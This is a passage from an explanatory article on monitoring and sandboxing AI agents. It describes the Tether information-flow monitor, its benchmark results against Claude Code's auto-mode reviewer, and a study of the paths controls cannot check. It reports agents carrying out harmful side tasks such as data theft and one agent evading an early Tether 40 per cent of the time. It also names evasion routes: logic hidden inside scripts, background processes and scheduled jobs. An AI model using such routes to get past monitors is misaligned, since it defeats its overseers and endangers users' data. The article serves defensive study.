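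1. It runs the command on a temporary layer above the real file system, so changes don't reach the real files yet. A proxy holds any network request.
2. It records the command's system calls and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
3. It checks each action against the policy and updates the labels. If a process reads the inventory and then writes the report, the report becomes sensitive.
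4. If the policy permits every action, Tether keeps the changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

The company now needs one main rule, which blocks the upload of any file that isn't public, however many copies the agent has made. Unlike a command gate, Tether also doesn't have to predict a command's effects from its text. But system calls don't show what a process does with data in its own memory, so if a program reads the inventory and then writes an unrelated file, Tether marks that file as sensitive too.

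### How Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with the reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode by replaying recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks of programming and system administration. In some sessions, the agent also had a harmful side task, such as stealing data. The reviewer ran first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy as written instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
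|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode reviewer, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode reviewer, with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The reviewer couldn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line didn't show what the scripts did. Tether could detect them because it recorded the scripts' effects. On one of the benchmarks, though, the reviewer with the written policy blocked 98.6 per cent of harmful sessions, almost as many as Tether, and had fewer false alarms.

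The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries that it couldn't follow. The researchers estimate that 28.2 per cent of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other need a person or a model to judge the content. For example, malicious code in a file that the agent is supposed to edit breaks no rule about where data may go.

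Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't called for, sometimes during a package installation. Another 17 came from broad searches that also opened secret files, and seven came from connections to sites not listed for the task.

A false-alarm rate below 5 per cent can still be a nuisance, because attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, then at Tether's rates it would block that session and about 47 harmless ones. Someone investigating the blocks would find a real attack about once in 48 cases, and might well give up before finding one.

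The researchers also told an agent to try to get past Tether. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against an early version and in none after they fixed gaps in the tracing. This test used only ten tasks and excluded actions that Tether doesn't model. Tether is still a prototype, with a slow tracing tool and no general way to inspect encrypted web traffic.

### Actions that miss the check

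In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can take effect, and work out which ones a control could check from each of eight positions. Controls above the kernel can't check five of these paths, even when several controls are combined. The five include background programs that keep running after a tool call ends and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler.

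A control in the kernel could check almost all of the 15, but it gets only details such as file paths and network addresses. These don't show which tool call or session an operation belongs to, or what the data contains. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining kernel monitoring with controls in the harness.

Most of this comes from analysing the designs, since the test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths. The tests also showed that a control's position sets only an upper limit on what it can cover. ActPlane, the kernel control tested, missed eight of 15 test actions because it monitors only selected operations.

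### Who writes the policy and keeps it current

To write Tether's 24-rule policy, the researchers had a language model propose a draft, tested it on sessions from the benchmarks, and had the model revise it until it blocked the attacks without stopping too much legitimate work. They also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the policy guarantees seven properties, including that data marked secret never enters the agent's context.

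These proofs catch a policy that doesn't do what its author intended, a common mistake in sudoers files, but they can't catch a policy whose author intended the wrong thing. If nobody marks the customer list as sensitive, all seven proofs still hold and Tether lets the agent upload the list.

Sistla and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the model's first draft contained, so their results don't show how much an administrator could trust one. Because they refined the policy on benchmark sessions, a new policy for unfamiliar work would probably do worse. Somebody also has to specify the sensitive files and permitted sites for each task. The researchers did this from the task descriptions, without using information about the attacks.

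Independent tests of such systems are rare. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published study in which attackers adapted their methods to a policy-based monitor. It tested Progent, which applies rules to tool names and arguments and can only tighten those rules as a task proceeds. Progent withstood the attacks, but the study used only one attack template.

SEAgent's and Tether's designers tested their own systems on benchmarks with fixed tasks, and chose the labels and policies themselves. Such tests can show that a mechanism works with a good policy, but not whether people will maintain one when tools change, new projects need other files and a deadline makes an exemption tempting. Docker's trouble with `clone3` and the permissive SELinux rules on Android phones both arose during this kind of upkeep. Sistla and colleagues estimate the effort behind practical SELinux policies at around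 five years.

A sandbox that needs only a list of directories and sites should be easier to maintain than labels on every tool or file, which is a good reason to start with a sandbox. A better comparison would be to give several teams different controls for a few months, then count the tasks each control blocked, the exemptions people added and how many of those exemptions they still needed.
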